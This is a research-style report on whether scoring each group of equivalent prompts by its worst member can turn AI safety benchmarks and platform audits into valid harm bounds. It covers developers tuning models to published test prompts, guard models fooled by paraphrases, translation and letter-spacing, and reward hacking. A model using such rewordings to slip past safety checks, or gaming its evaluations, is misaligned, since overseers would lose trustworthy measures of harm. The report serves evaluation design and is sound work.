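# Can the Worst Score over Equivalent Prompts Turn an AI Safety Benchmark into a Bound on Harm?

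## What it means for a safety score to certify a harm bound

A safety benchmark uses a set of test prompts and a scoring rule to measure how often a language model gives harmful responses. Large AI developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and Kaur (2026) reports in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as their main empirical evidence. Developers therefore have a reason to lower their scores as easily as they can, for example by training the model on the test prompts or on rewordings of them. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) studied a similar weakness in audits of online platforms. They proved that scoring each group of equivalent items by its worst member restores a valid upper limit on harm. This section explains what a score can establish, before the report asks whether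 the same method works for language models.

A user who wants a forged sick note might type "Write me a fake doctor's note so I can skip work on Monday." Another might type "I wasn't ill on Monday, so make me a clinic letter that says I was." A third might type "My boss wants proof I was sick on Monday. I was fine, but draft what a GP would have signed." Suppose a model refuses the first two requests and writes the letter for the third. A benchmark that includes only the first request gives the model a perfect mark on that item, even though the model forges the note for the third user. The tester has learned only that the model refused one wording of the request under the test's settings.

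### The basic terms

The three sentences share an intent, meaning that they ask for the same thing in different words. An equivalence class is the set of all prompts that a test treats as having the same meaning and the same harm. On a platform, it is the set of all versions of a piece of content. People have to decide whether the third sentence belongs with the first, and they can get this wrong. The canonical prompt is the one wording of an intent that a benchmark publishes and normally tests.

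A judge decides whether a response is harmful. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge's verdict from the true success criterion, which we can think of as an expert's ruling on whether the response breaks the stated policy. Testers usually observe only the judge's verdict, although they care about the true criterion.

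The most common score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the judge records a harmful response. The name comes from red teaming, where testers deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading because the rate counts goals, not attacks. A tester who makes many attempts at each goal, and counts the goal as met if any attempt works, gets a higher rate from the same model. In one published comparison they examined, a method with a rate of 0.89 had sampled 392 responses per prompt, while a method with a rate of 0.31 had sampled one. A prompt that works one time in a hundred has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

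The worst-case score, which Burnat and Davidson call the semantic envelope, also takes a maximum, but over wordings. It takes the highest harm score among the tested wordings in each equivalence class, then averages these scores over classes. With a yes-or-no judge, a class scores 1 if any tested wording gets a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The sick-note class scores 0 on its canonical prompt and 1 in the worst case.

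The gap can be large on real models. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 370 harmful intents, each written in five forms: the canonical English prompt, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old Google model, gave harmful responses to 14.9% of the canonical prompts, but for 27.8% of the intents it gave a harmful response to at least one form. For GPT-4o, the figures were 5.4% and 12.4%. Depending on the model, between 15% and 39% of intents were refused in some forms but not in others.

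The 27.8% figure is the share of intents for which at least one of five forms fails. It is not the share of harmful requests that would succeed, since users who pick one of the safer forms get a refusal. The worst-case score is therefore useful for a different kind of claim than the 14.9% figure and is not a correction of it.

### Comparing, estimating and bounding

People use safety scores to support at least three claims: that one model is safer than another, that a model responds harmfully to some percentage of harmful requests, and that this percentage is no higher than some figure. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

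A comparison needs both models to face the same measurement, and using the same prompts and the same judge does not guarantee that. Let α be the true rate of harmful responses. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected score as

expected score = (judge sensitivity) × α + (false-alarm rate) × (1 − α)

where judge sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. They describe two systems with the same true rate, 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. One system still scores 0.60 and the other 0.46. This happens, for instance, if the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30 on the first system, against 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. And even a sound comparison leaves the level of harm open, because the safer of two models may still be dangerous.

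A score can estimate harm only if the test prompts resemble what users send. Most benchmark designers make little attempt to ensure this. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of prompts passed or failed. This share is an observed frequency on a chosen list of prompts, though benchmark papers sometimes call it a probability of unsafe behaviour. To show the difference, Yu and colleagues multiplied failure rates by how common each kind of request is in a log of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an early Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hateful ones. These refusal rates are close, but hateful requests are almost three times as common in the log, so the estimated exposure is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and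 7 in 100,000 for hate.

An upper bound requires more evidence because it has to hold for requests that nobody tested. One harmful response proves that the model can produce it, but the absence of harmful responses is much harder to interpret. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper ones. A harm bound is a weaker claim than an upper bound on capability. It limits how often harm occurs across a stated population of requests, and ordinary statistics can establish that limit if the sample is fair. Kaur calculates that if a model's true harm rate is 1%, the chance that 299 independent prompts in a row produce no harmful responses is just under 5%. A tester who sees that result therefore has decent grounds for putting the rate below 1%.

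The bound depends on the sample of prompts being fair. Kaur lists three conditions for inferring safety in use from a test: enough prompts, prompts that represent real use, and robustness that extends beyond the tested prompts. Tuning to the test means changing a model so that it scores better on the tested prompts or their rewordings, whether or not it becomes safer elsewhere. This undermines the third condition, and adding more prompts of the same published kind does not restore it.

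### The form of a bound

Burnat and Davidson give the general shape. A score certifies harm if

H(x) ≤ γ M(x) + β, for every admissible x.

Here x is what the measured party chooses. For a platform it is the mix of content it recommends, and for a developer it would be the model it releases. H is the true rate of harm, between 0 and 1, and M is the measured score on the same scale. The multiplier γ (gamma) converts score into harm. It has to exceed 1 when the scoring under-reports harm. If a typical harmful item scores only 0.5, a score of 0.1 can stand for a harm rate of 0.2, so γ must be at least 2. The constant β (beta) allows for harm that can be present even when the score is zero, for example because an annotator labelled a harmful item as harmless. A certificate is a bound of this kind published with the assumptions, test procedure and measurements it rests on.

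The words "for every x" mean that a bound must hold for every model a developer could release, including models no one has measured. A researcher who measured fifty models, plotted H against M, and drew a line above all fifty points would still need an argument that no other model a developer could release would land above that line.

The sick-note example shows how demanding this requirement is. Suppose users send the first wording 50% of the time, the second 30% and the third 20%, and that the judge makes no mistakes. The benchmark contains only the first wording. The earlier model refuses the first two wordings and complies with the third, so M = 0 and H = 0.2. Since γM is zero for any γ, β must be at least 0.2. But the developer could also have released a model that refuses only the first wording. That model would still score 0, but its harm rate would be 0.5, so a bound that covers every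 possible model needs a β of at least 0.5 for this intent. If the tester instead takes the worst score over all three wordings, both models score 1, and H ≤ M holds with γ = 1 and β = 0, because an average over wordings can't exceed the maximum. This bound is loose, though, since the first model scores 1 with a harm rate of only 0.2.

A score can satisfy the inequality without usefully limiting harm. If β = 1, any score satisfies it, even a random one, because H cannot exceed 1. A very large γ can make the bound just as uninformative. Burnat and Davidson observe that if every harmful item gets a score of at least some small δ, then the raw score certifies harm with γ = 1/δ and β = 0. With δ = 0.01, a measured score of 0.20 guarantees only that the harm rate is at most 20, or 2,000%.

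A bound also has to be useful, so γM + β must at least be below 1 at the score the auditor would accept. With γ = 1.25, β = 0.05 and a score of 0.20, the ceiling on harm is 0.30. Whether that is good enough depends on the harm: it might be acceptable for rude jokes but would be far too high for weapons advice. Burnat and Davidson also require the constants to come from a scoring profile that the auditor publishes before observing what the platform does. Otherwise, an auditor could pick constants to fit the case.

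### Goodhart's law and the order of moves

The reason for insisting on every x goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

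Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the ways this can happen into four:

- Regressional: the score is the true goal plus noise, so whoever selects the best scores also selects for lucky noise. Drafting basketball players on height alone is the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019).
- Extremal: selection pushes the score into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds.
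- Causal: the person using the score intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the goal, like a teacher who raises marks without teaching anything.
- Adversarial: another party, with goals of its own, acts on the score knowing that someone will rely on it.

The adversarial variant is the one that matters here. The other three can arise when nobody wants a misleading score, and a careful tester can often allow for them. Under the adversarial variant, the error ends up wherever the measured party can most easily put it. Manheim and Garrabrant include the story, possibly a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Something similar can happen without dishonesty by the developer. A team that patches every failure on a public list of prompts, and then stops because the score looks good, ends up with the same kind of model as a team that set out to cheat.

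What the measured party can do depends on who moves first. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), one player, Jury, publishes a rule for sorting people into two groups, and the other, Contestant, adjusts to it. In Burnat and Davidson's audit, the auditor publishes the protocol, the scoring rule and the pass mark, and the platform picks its best response. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) describe AI benchmarks the same way in *Leaderboard Incentives*. A designer sets the evaluation protocol, and competing developers then decide how much to spend on benchmark-specific improvements. They prove that under current benchmarks the developers' contest has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers choose, at least one of them could do better by changing its own choice.

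The designer has some power as first mover, because the way a leaderboard combines scores affects how hard it is to rig. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top of the leaderboard. The median was 13 tasks when the leaderboard averages scores, and 22 when it ranks models by how often they beat their rivals. But these results concern rank, and a developer whose safety score only has to fall below a pass mark has no rivals to overtake. Making first place harder to reach also doesn't bound harm.

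The bound that a score can support depends on whether the tester publishes the prompts before the developer fixes the model. If the prompts come first, as with most public benchmarks, the developer can choose, out of all the models it could build, one that does well on those prompts, and any bound must hold despite that choice. If the developer fixes the model first and the tester then draws paraphrases that the developer never sees, the developer cannot tailor the model to them, and calculations like Kaur's apply again to the population the tester draws from.

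The question is whether a score that rates each intent by its worst tested wording still usefully bounds real harm when the developer knew the scoring rule before finishing the model. Burnat and Davidson answered this for a platform that chooses which posts to show. Such a platform can replace one version of a harmful post with another that is just as harmful. A developer chooses how a model behaves, so it can make the response to one wording safe and leave the response to another as harmful as before.

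## How platforms can improve a compliance figure without reducing harm

A recommender system is software that picks which posts, videos and ads a platform shows each user. The UK and the European Union both regulate these systems, and Burnat and Davidson argue that regulators in both places increasingly accept single-number metrics as evidence of compliance. This somewhat overstates the role of metrics in the rules, which so far mostly require platforms to have processes and keep records. But platforms do give figures to regulators, regulators run informal tests of their own, and at least one company has assigned staff to do well in such a test.

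### What the UK asks for

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risks on their services and protect users from illegal content. It also gives them further duties towards children, which Ofcom (2026), the UK communications regulator, summarised in March. Platforms must not make pornography, or material on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, available to under-18s at all. They must also not push other harmful content, such as violent material and dangerous challenges, to children in their feeds.

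Ofcom writes codes of practice that recommend measures for meeting these duties. A platform that follows the recommended measures counts as complying with the relevant duty. It can use another method if it records how that method meets the duty.

The closest thing to an exposure metric is a measure in Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a consolidated draft from June. It covers platforms that test recommender changes on the live service and face a medium or high risk of at least two listed harms, such as terrorism, hate and drugs. During a test, the platform should count the items it identifies as illegal after a complaint, and record how many times each was shown (impressions) and to how many different users (reach). It should then compare the new design with the old one, and log the results and the design it chose.

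A platform follows the measure by collecting and analysing the figures, whatever they turn out to be. The measure sets no limit on exposure and does not require the platform to pick the safer design. The log is for the platform's own staff.

The count also covers only items that users have complained about, so it can miss other copies of the same content. Suppose a platform hosts ten copies of one illegal video, and its current recommender shows one copy 10,000 times. A viewer complains, a moderator confirms that the video is illegal, and the log records one item with 10,000 impressions. A proposed recommender spreads the same 10,000 impressions evenly over the ten copies. If one viewer again complains about one copy, the log records one item with 1,000 impressions. Measured exposure falls by 90% even though users see the video just as often.

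The example assumes that nobody complains about the other nine copies and that moderators don't trace them. Ofcom allows platforms to use equivalent metrics, so a careful platform could group the copies and record 10,000 impressions both times. But a platform that counts each copy separately can get the lower figure without trying to cheat, because its recommender might spread views across copies for ordinary commercial reasons.

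The Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety, raised a related objection in a response to Ofcom. It opposed measuring success by the unweighted prevalence of harmful content, partly because prevalence leaves out how many users the content reaches. Recording impressions and reach partly answers this objection, but only for content that somebody complained about.

Burnat and Davidson trace the testing measure to paragraph 14.16 of a consultation that Ofcom opened in June 2025. They also cite paragraph 14.8, where Ofcom names the "gaming" of recommender systems as a major risk. Ofcom was referring to users who act in bad faith and manipulate the signals that a recommender ranks by, for instance with fake likes. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge this in a footnote and use the word for manipulation by the platform itself. Paragraph 14.8 is therefore not evidence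 that Ofcom expected platforms to game its metrics.

Under the consultation's main proposal for recommenders, as Smith (2025) described it in *Ofcom’s proactive technology measures*, platforms would keep potentially illegal content out of feeds until moderators had found it to be legal. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, recommends a narrower measure, in which certain platforms take illegal content out of children's feeds. The online safety minister laid the amended codes before Parliament the same day. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, explained that if neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom may issue the codes, and the new measures take effect 21 days after that. They are therefore not yet in force in early December 2026. Neither announcement includes a new score for recommender systems.

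Ofcom can also use evidence that platforms supply, but the value of that evidence depends on how the platforms count. Ofcom has been sending large platforms legally binding requests for information about their recommenders, according to its *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026). In October, Ofcom (2026) announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report on what it does when users report suspected hate and terror content.

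A survey of children is harder for a platform to influence. In May, Ofcom (2026) criticised TikTok and YouTube for failing to set out how they would make their feeds safe for children. According to the radio station LBC (2026), the companies maintained that their feeds were already safe. Ofcom had surveyed 11- to 17-year-olds in late 2025, a few months after the children's duties took effect. About seven in ten said they had come across harmful content, much the same as before the duties. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a House of Lords transcript from 3 November, the chair refers to a newer Ofcom report that found no significant change after nine months.

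Changing a video's metadata wouldn't improve the results of these surveys, because the children report what they saw. But the surveys don't measure any one platform's recommender or prove that anyone manipulated a figure.

### What the EU asks for

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect the privacy, safety and security of minors. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to manage the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal content.

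On 14 July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors. Following them is voluntary, but the Commission will use them as a benchmark for compliance with Article 28(1), according to National Law Review's *European Commission Issues Guidelines on the Protection of Minors* (2025). The guidelines' advice on recommenders is largely about inputs. According to *Protection of minors on online platforms* (2025), a briefing by the law firm A&L Goodbody, a recommender should not rely on signals such as watch time and click-through rates unless the platform has assessed whether this is in minors' best interests.

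EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the EU's data protection board adopted in final form on 17 September, advises platforms to present their recommender options equally and not to nudge users towards the one based on profiling. It also advises platforms to stop collecting data for profiling a user while that user has the non-profiling option switched on.

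A platform could follow all of this advice without calculating how much harmful content minors see. An auditor who wants to know the amount has to devise a way to measure it, and the platform controls much of what the auditor measures.

### The platform's levers

Consider a video that encourages teenagers to starve themselves. An auditor wants to know how often the platform recommends it and others like it to minors. Nobody can watch everything, so the auditor runs an automatic classifier over whatever the platform displays or records about each item. Burnat and Davidson list the choices a recommender already controls that could lower the classifier's score:

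- **Thumbnail and caption.** The platform can present the video with a picture of a bowl of fruit instead of an emaciated body. An audit that reads thumbnails gives it a lower score, and the video itself is unchanged.
- **Duplicates.** If several users have posted the same advice in different words, the platform can rank highest the copy whose wording the classifier misses.
- **Translation.** The platform can show a localised version in a language the classifier handles badly, to viewers who understand it perfectly well.
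- **Summary or excerpt.** An automatic preview may leave out the harmful part, which the viewer reaches after clicking.
- **Labels and metadata.** An audit that relies on the platform's own category for a video will treat it differently under "fitness" than under "eating disorders".

All of these are ordinary product decisions. Platforms already test thumbnails and choose between duplicates. If engineers add the audit score to the recommender's objectives, the software may select low-scoring versions without anyone planning it.

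Classifiers are plausibly weak enough for this to work. Burnat and Davidson cite HateCheck, a public suite of 3,728 test cases for hate-speech detectors, whose developers found that moderation models often fail when a keyword or spelling changes. However, Burnat and Davidson do not document a platform that has exploited this weakness. They took some content from HateCheck but made up the classifier scores and the platform's incentives, and they call their example illustrative.

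A swap may also change the harm itself. If a dull thumbnail attracts fewer viewers, the platform has reduced harm a little and its score a lot. A swap distorts an audit most when it changes only what the auditor reads, such as a metadata field that no viewer sees.

### Meta and the searches regulators ran

The best-documented case of a company managing a regulator's figure involved advertising. Reuters (2025) reviewed internal documents covering four years from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In 2024, Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam ads on both platforms, many with fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, which comes to nearly $8 billion on that year's revenue of $164.5 billion.

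Meta runs a public database, the Ad Library, where anyone can search its ads by keyword. Meta's staff realised that Japanese regulators were using these searches as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams. The compliance figure was the number of scam ads a search returned.

Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and they found none in the last four days of the effort. They described the aim as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making the ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

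A prominent Japanese legislator told local media that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta then added the tactic to what staff called a "general global playbook" and drew up lists of keywords that regulators in other countries might search for.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library is not misleading. He pointed out that Meta also removes them from its platforms, and argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

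Stone is right that the deletions were real, so harm in Japan presumably fell somewhat. His inference that fewer scam ads in the ad library means fewer on the platform is weaker, because it relies on the searches being a fair sample of all ads, and Meta's staff had chosen them to match the regulators' searches. Suppose Japanese users were exposed to 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' favourite keywords turned up 500 of them. Deleting those 500 would reduce the search figure to zero but cut the total number of scam ads by only 5%. Reuters gives no before-and-after count of all scam ads in Japan, so the real reduction could have been much larger, or smaller.

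Stone also cited a 50% fall in user reports of scams over the past year. This is better evidence than the searches because ordinary users don't limit themselves to a regulator's keywords. But reports would also fall if people gave up reporting scams.

In the Japanese case, Meta removed the ads that the test would find and could leave the rest alone, much as a developer might patch a model on published prompts. It didn't swap one version of an ad for a milder one, so the case did not involve equivalent content in Burnat and Davidson's sense. Scoring each group of equivalent ads by its worst member would have made no difference if every ad the search returned was clean. A regulator could have learned more from search terms that Meta couldn't predict, or from a random sample of the ads users saw.

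Meta also changed the library's search to show only active ads by default, so results left out ads the company had already blocked. This lowered the number of scam ads a search returned without removing any from users' feeds. One reasonable argument for the change is that active ads are closer to what users see today. But it is a problem for a regulator who compares this year's count with last year's, or who wants to know how many scams ran last month.

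After another change, Meta's systems rechecked every ad that appeared in a new search. This probably caught some fraud, but it also meant that searching could itself remove scams from later results. A regulator who searched for "free gift" twice might find fewer scams the second time, even if scams had not declined among ads that nobody searched for. Managers also proposed dropping keyword search altogether. Meta decided against it because it was wary of how regulators would react, and Stone said the company is not considering it.

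### Scam ads that moved abroad

The government's figure in Taiwan improved because harm there fell, but some of the harm moved elsewhere. Taiwan passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to verify financial advertisers, and later extended it to all advertisers, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines could exceed the company's profit in Taiwan.

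Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96% and ads that impersonate people by 94%. In Meta's own tests in markets with mandatory verification, scam ads fell immediately by up to 29%. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the ministry counted particular kinds of scam over a longer period. Taiwan had also built its own system to scan ads and a portal for citizens to report fraud.

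Many scammers advertise in several countries at once. When verification stopped an ad from running in Taiwan, Meta's system showed it more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. According to an internal document from March 2025, revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and the same "would go for harm as well". Staff concluded that unless Meta enforced verification everywhere, it would mostly be moving scams from one country to another. They considered verifying all advertisers even where the law didn't require it, planned to announce this in 2025, and then dropped the idea.

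Stone replied that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that Meta's targets have reduced scams overall. Reuters does not report how much of Taiwan's reduction reappeared abroad, so we can't tell how far the worldwide total fell. The regulator eventually fined Meta about $590,000 in 2025 for four violations of the Taiwanese rules.

Taiwan's figures could overstate the global benefit without being falsified, because they covered only one country and the ads could move elsewhere. Moving an ad changes its audience, so it isn't a swap between equivalent versions. Burnat and Davidson list a similar problem, harm moving from one platform to another, among those their method does not address.

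Burnat and Davidson's proof assumes a published protocol that the platform can no longer change, so it also leaves out bargaining over the rules, which Meta's documents describe at some length. A company that bargains successfully has less need to manipulate a measurement later. Meta's playbook advised staff to offer regulators a voluntary verification scheme a year before an expected law, ask for time to let it work, and seek extensions if a mandate came anyway. In Hong Kong, Meta helped financial regulators draft a voluntary "anti-scam charter", and one of its lobbyists later reported that the final wording required no new commitments or product development. The regulators told Reuters that verification is only one of many ways to protect investors, and that those involved in the charter had no power to impose it.

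## The worst-score repair for platform audits and its proof

In May 2026, Burnat and Davidson proposed a repair that stops a platform from improving its score by swapping one version of harmful content for another. The proof uses only averages and maximums, but it assumes the auditor settles several things before the platform responds.

### The model

The auditor starts from a finite list of variants, each of which is one version of one item. For example, the video that encourages starvation is one variant with its original thumbnail and another with the bowl of fruit. The auditor publishes a list of changes that leave meaning and harm intact, such as a new thumbnail or a translation, and links any two variants that differ by one such change. Variants joined by a chain of links form an equivalence class. The auditor labels each class as harmful or harmless, and we assume for now that the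 label is right for every member.

The platform chooses x, which gives each variant v a share x(v) of all recommendations. The shares add up to 1. A detector gives each variant a score m(v) between 0 and 1. The measured score and the true harm are then

M(x) = the sum of x(v) × m(v) over all variants

H(x) = the sum of x(v) over the variants in harmful classes

If 30% of recommendations are for harmful items, H is 0.3. The platform passes if M(x) ≤ τ, where τ (tau) is the audit budget.

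Burnat and Davidson also give each variant a utility, which stands for what the platform gains by showing it, and assume that the platform picks the most profitable mix that passes. They need this assumption to simulate a platform, but the proof doesn't use it. In *Strategic Classification*, by contrast, the outcome depends on what manipulation costs. In one of its examples, a school predicts how well a child will do from the number of books in the family's home. Parents can buy an attic full of unread books, and whether they do depends on the price. An auditor seldom knows what manipulation costs a platform, but a bound that holds for every x doesn't require this information.

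### Why direct scoring fails

Direct scoring uses the detector's score for whichever variant the platform shows. Suppose a harmful class has two variants, scored 0.90 and 0.10. A platform that recommends only the first has H = 1 and M = 0.90. If it switches to recommending only the second, H is still 1 but M falls to 0.10, and the platform passes at τ = 0.20.

The same argument works in general. If a class has two variants v₁ and v₂ with m(v₁) > m(v₂), moving all exposure from v₁ to v₂ leaves every class's share unchanged. Harm therefore doesn't change, but M drops from m(v₁) to m(v₂). Burnat and Davidson call a score manipulation invariant if it depends only on how much exposure each class receives. Direct scoring has this property only if the detector gives the same score to all variants in each class.

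Real detectors fall well short of that. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open guard models, which check a language model's responses for harmful content. One gave a safety score of 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", though both are harmless refusals. Among responses that a guard model had confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that the same model rated safe. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because one small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning.

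*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) found that Google's Perspective, an older moderation model, caught 98.6% of plainly worded expressions of hatred but only 74.0% of hateful sentences with spaces between letters. So the condition that makes direct scoring manipulable is easy to meet.

### The class maximum as the smallest repair

The worst-case score replaces both scores in the two-variant example with 0.90, so the platform gains nothing by swapping the variants. In a platform audit, it weights each class's maximum score by the class's share of recommendations.

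Many other replacement scores would also stop the swap. Burnat and Davidson consider all those that meet two conditions: every variant in a class gets the same score, and no variant gets less than the detector originally gave it. They prove that the class maximum is the smallest of these. If a replacement meets both conditions and gives a class the score s, then s can't be below any member's original score, so it can't be below the largest of them, which is the class maximum. The class maximum also meets both conditions, so it is the smallest score allowed. In the example, 0.95 or 1 would also be allowed but needlessly harsh.

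The mean fails the second condition. It would stop the swap by giving both variants 0.50, but this lowers the score of a version that the detector has already caught. The platform could also dilute the mean by persuading the auditor to add eight more rewordings to the class, each scored 0.10. The mean of the ten variants would then be 0.18, while the maximum would stay at 0.90. Under the mean, the platform could therefore show nothing but this harmful class and still pass at τ = 0.20.

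Pinneri and Louizos found a related problem when they retrained guard models to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. Using the mean score as the common target reduced accuracy by about 1%, apparently because it pushed scores towards "safe". They were training a detector, not designing an audit, so this result is only suggestive for audits.

Taking the maximum also spreads false positives. If the detector wrongly gives 0.90 to one translation of a harmless recipe, every version of the recipe scores 0.90, and the platform has a reason to stop recommending it.

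### From a score to a ceiling on harm

Let α (alpha) be the lowest class maximum among the harmful classes. If there are three harmful classes with maximums of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.90, then α = 0.85. Burnat and Davidson prove that, for every x,

H(x) ≤ M(x) / α

where M is now the worst-case score. Consider a harmful class that receives a share s of all recommendations. Each of its variants scores at least α, so the class adds at least α × s to M. Adding up over all the harmful classes gives at least α × H(x). Harmless classes can only add to the score, since no score is negative. Therefore M(x) ≥ α × H(x), and dividing by α gives the bound, as long as α is above zero.

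In the general form H ≤ γM + β, this means γ = 1/α and β = 0. A platform that passes the audit has M ≤ τ, so its harm is at most τ/α. With τ = 0.20 and α = 0.85, this bound is 0.235.

The worst-case score puts an upper limit on a platform's harm, but it doesn't reliably rank platforms, because one with a lower score can do more harm. Suppose two harmless classes have maximum scores of 0.14 and 0.05, and a harmful class has a maximum of 0.85. A platform that shows only the first harmless class scores 0.14 and does no harm. A platform that gives 90% of its recommendations to the second harmless class and 10% to the harmful class scores 0.13 and has a harm rate of 0.10.

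Something like this is nearly unavoidable. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when it is safe to optimise a stand-in for a true goal. They call the pair hackable if some change improves the stand-in while making the true outcome worse. They prove that if the optimiser can mix its options in any proportion, and neither measure is constant, a stand-in is unhackable only if it ranks all the mixes as the true goal does. A platform choosing x can mix freely, so their theorem applies. The worst-case score would rank platforms correctly only if all harmful classes had the same maximum and all harmless classes shared a lower one. A regulator can therefore use the bound to conclude that harm is below 0.235, but can't infer from a fall in the score that harm fell.

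An auditor that can find α may not need a detector, because finding α requires knowing which classes are harmful. If the auditor has correctly labelled every class and knows how often the platform showed each one, it can add up the harmful shares to get H exactly, and M/α is never smaller than H. The detector score is more useful when the auditor can defend a lower limit on α without labelling every class. For example, it might have good reason to think that every harmful class contains at least one blatant version that the detector catches, though that is a lot to know about a real platform.

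### A worked catalogue

Burnat and Davidson illustrate the repair with a made-up catalogue of ten variants in seven classes. Each harmful class has an original variant and a manipulated one that is equally harmful but scores much lower and is slightly more profitable.

| Class | Harmful? | Detector scores | Class mean | Class maximum | Highest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | no | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
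| B2 | no | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| B3 | no | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| B4 | no | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| H1 | yes | 0.95 and 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| H2 | yes | 0.85 and 0.10 | 0.475 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| H3 | yes | 0.90 and 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The budget is 0.20. Under direct scoring, the platform gives all its recommendations to the manipulated variant of H1. This is the most profitable item in the catalogue and it scores only 0.15, so the platform passes with a true harm of 1.000.

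Under the class maximum, H1 scores 0.95 however the platform presents it. The platform does best by showing mostly B4, the most profitable harmless class, and as much H1 as the limit of 0.20 on the average score allows. If p is the share of H1, then 0.14 × (1 − p) + 0.95 × p = 0.20, which gives p = 0.074, so true harm is 0.074. Under the class mean, H1 scores only 0.55, and the same calculation gives true harm of 0.146.

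| Scoring rule | α | Ceiling (τ/α) | Harm realised | Platform's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.10 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 0.820 |
| Class mean | 0.475 | 0.421 | 0.146 | 0.683 |
| Class maximum | 0.85 | 0.235 | 0.074 | 0.672 |

For direct scoring, α is the lowest score of any harmful variant, which makes the ceiling useless.

The realised harm of 0.074 depends on the utilities that Burnat and Davidson invented for this platform. Another platform with the same catalogue might earn more from B1 and H2. It could give H2 a share of 18.75% and still pass, since 0.8125 × 0.05 + 0.1875 × 0.85 = 0.20. No passing mix in this catalogue does more harm than that. The certified ceiling of 0.235 is higher still, because the proof leaves out whatever harmless content adds to the score. An auditor should publish 0.235, which can be calculated without knowing the platform's profits or how harmless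 content scores. Publishing 0.074 as a limit would be a mistake, because it describes only one simulated platform.

The platform's utility also falls, from 0.820 to 0.672 (about 18%), when the auditor moves from direct scoring to the class maximum. Whether a real platform would accept that loss is unknown. Tightening the budget to τ = 0.10 under direct scoring would not reduce harm, which remains at 1.000 because the platform moves everything to the manipulated variant of H2. Under the class maximum, harm falls to zero at the same budget.

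### When the labels are wrong

The proof so far assumes that every variant has the right label. Burnat and Davidson relax this by adding a term:

H(x) ≤ M(x) / α + η

Here α is the lowest maximum among the classes that the auditor labelled harmful, and η (eta) is an upper limit on the share of recommendations that can go to variants whose true harm differs from their class's label. The proof adds the step that true harm is at most the exposure labelled harmful plus the mislabelled exposure. The first is at most M/α by the earlier argument, and the second is at most η.

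With α = 0.90, η = 0.18 and a score of 0.20, the ceiling is 0.222 + 0.18, or about 0.402. With perfect labels it would be 0.222, so labelling error accounts for almost half of the ceiling.

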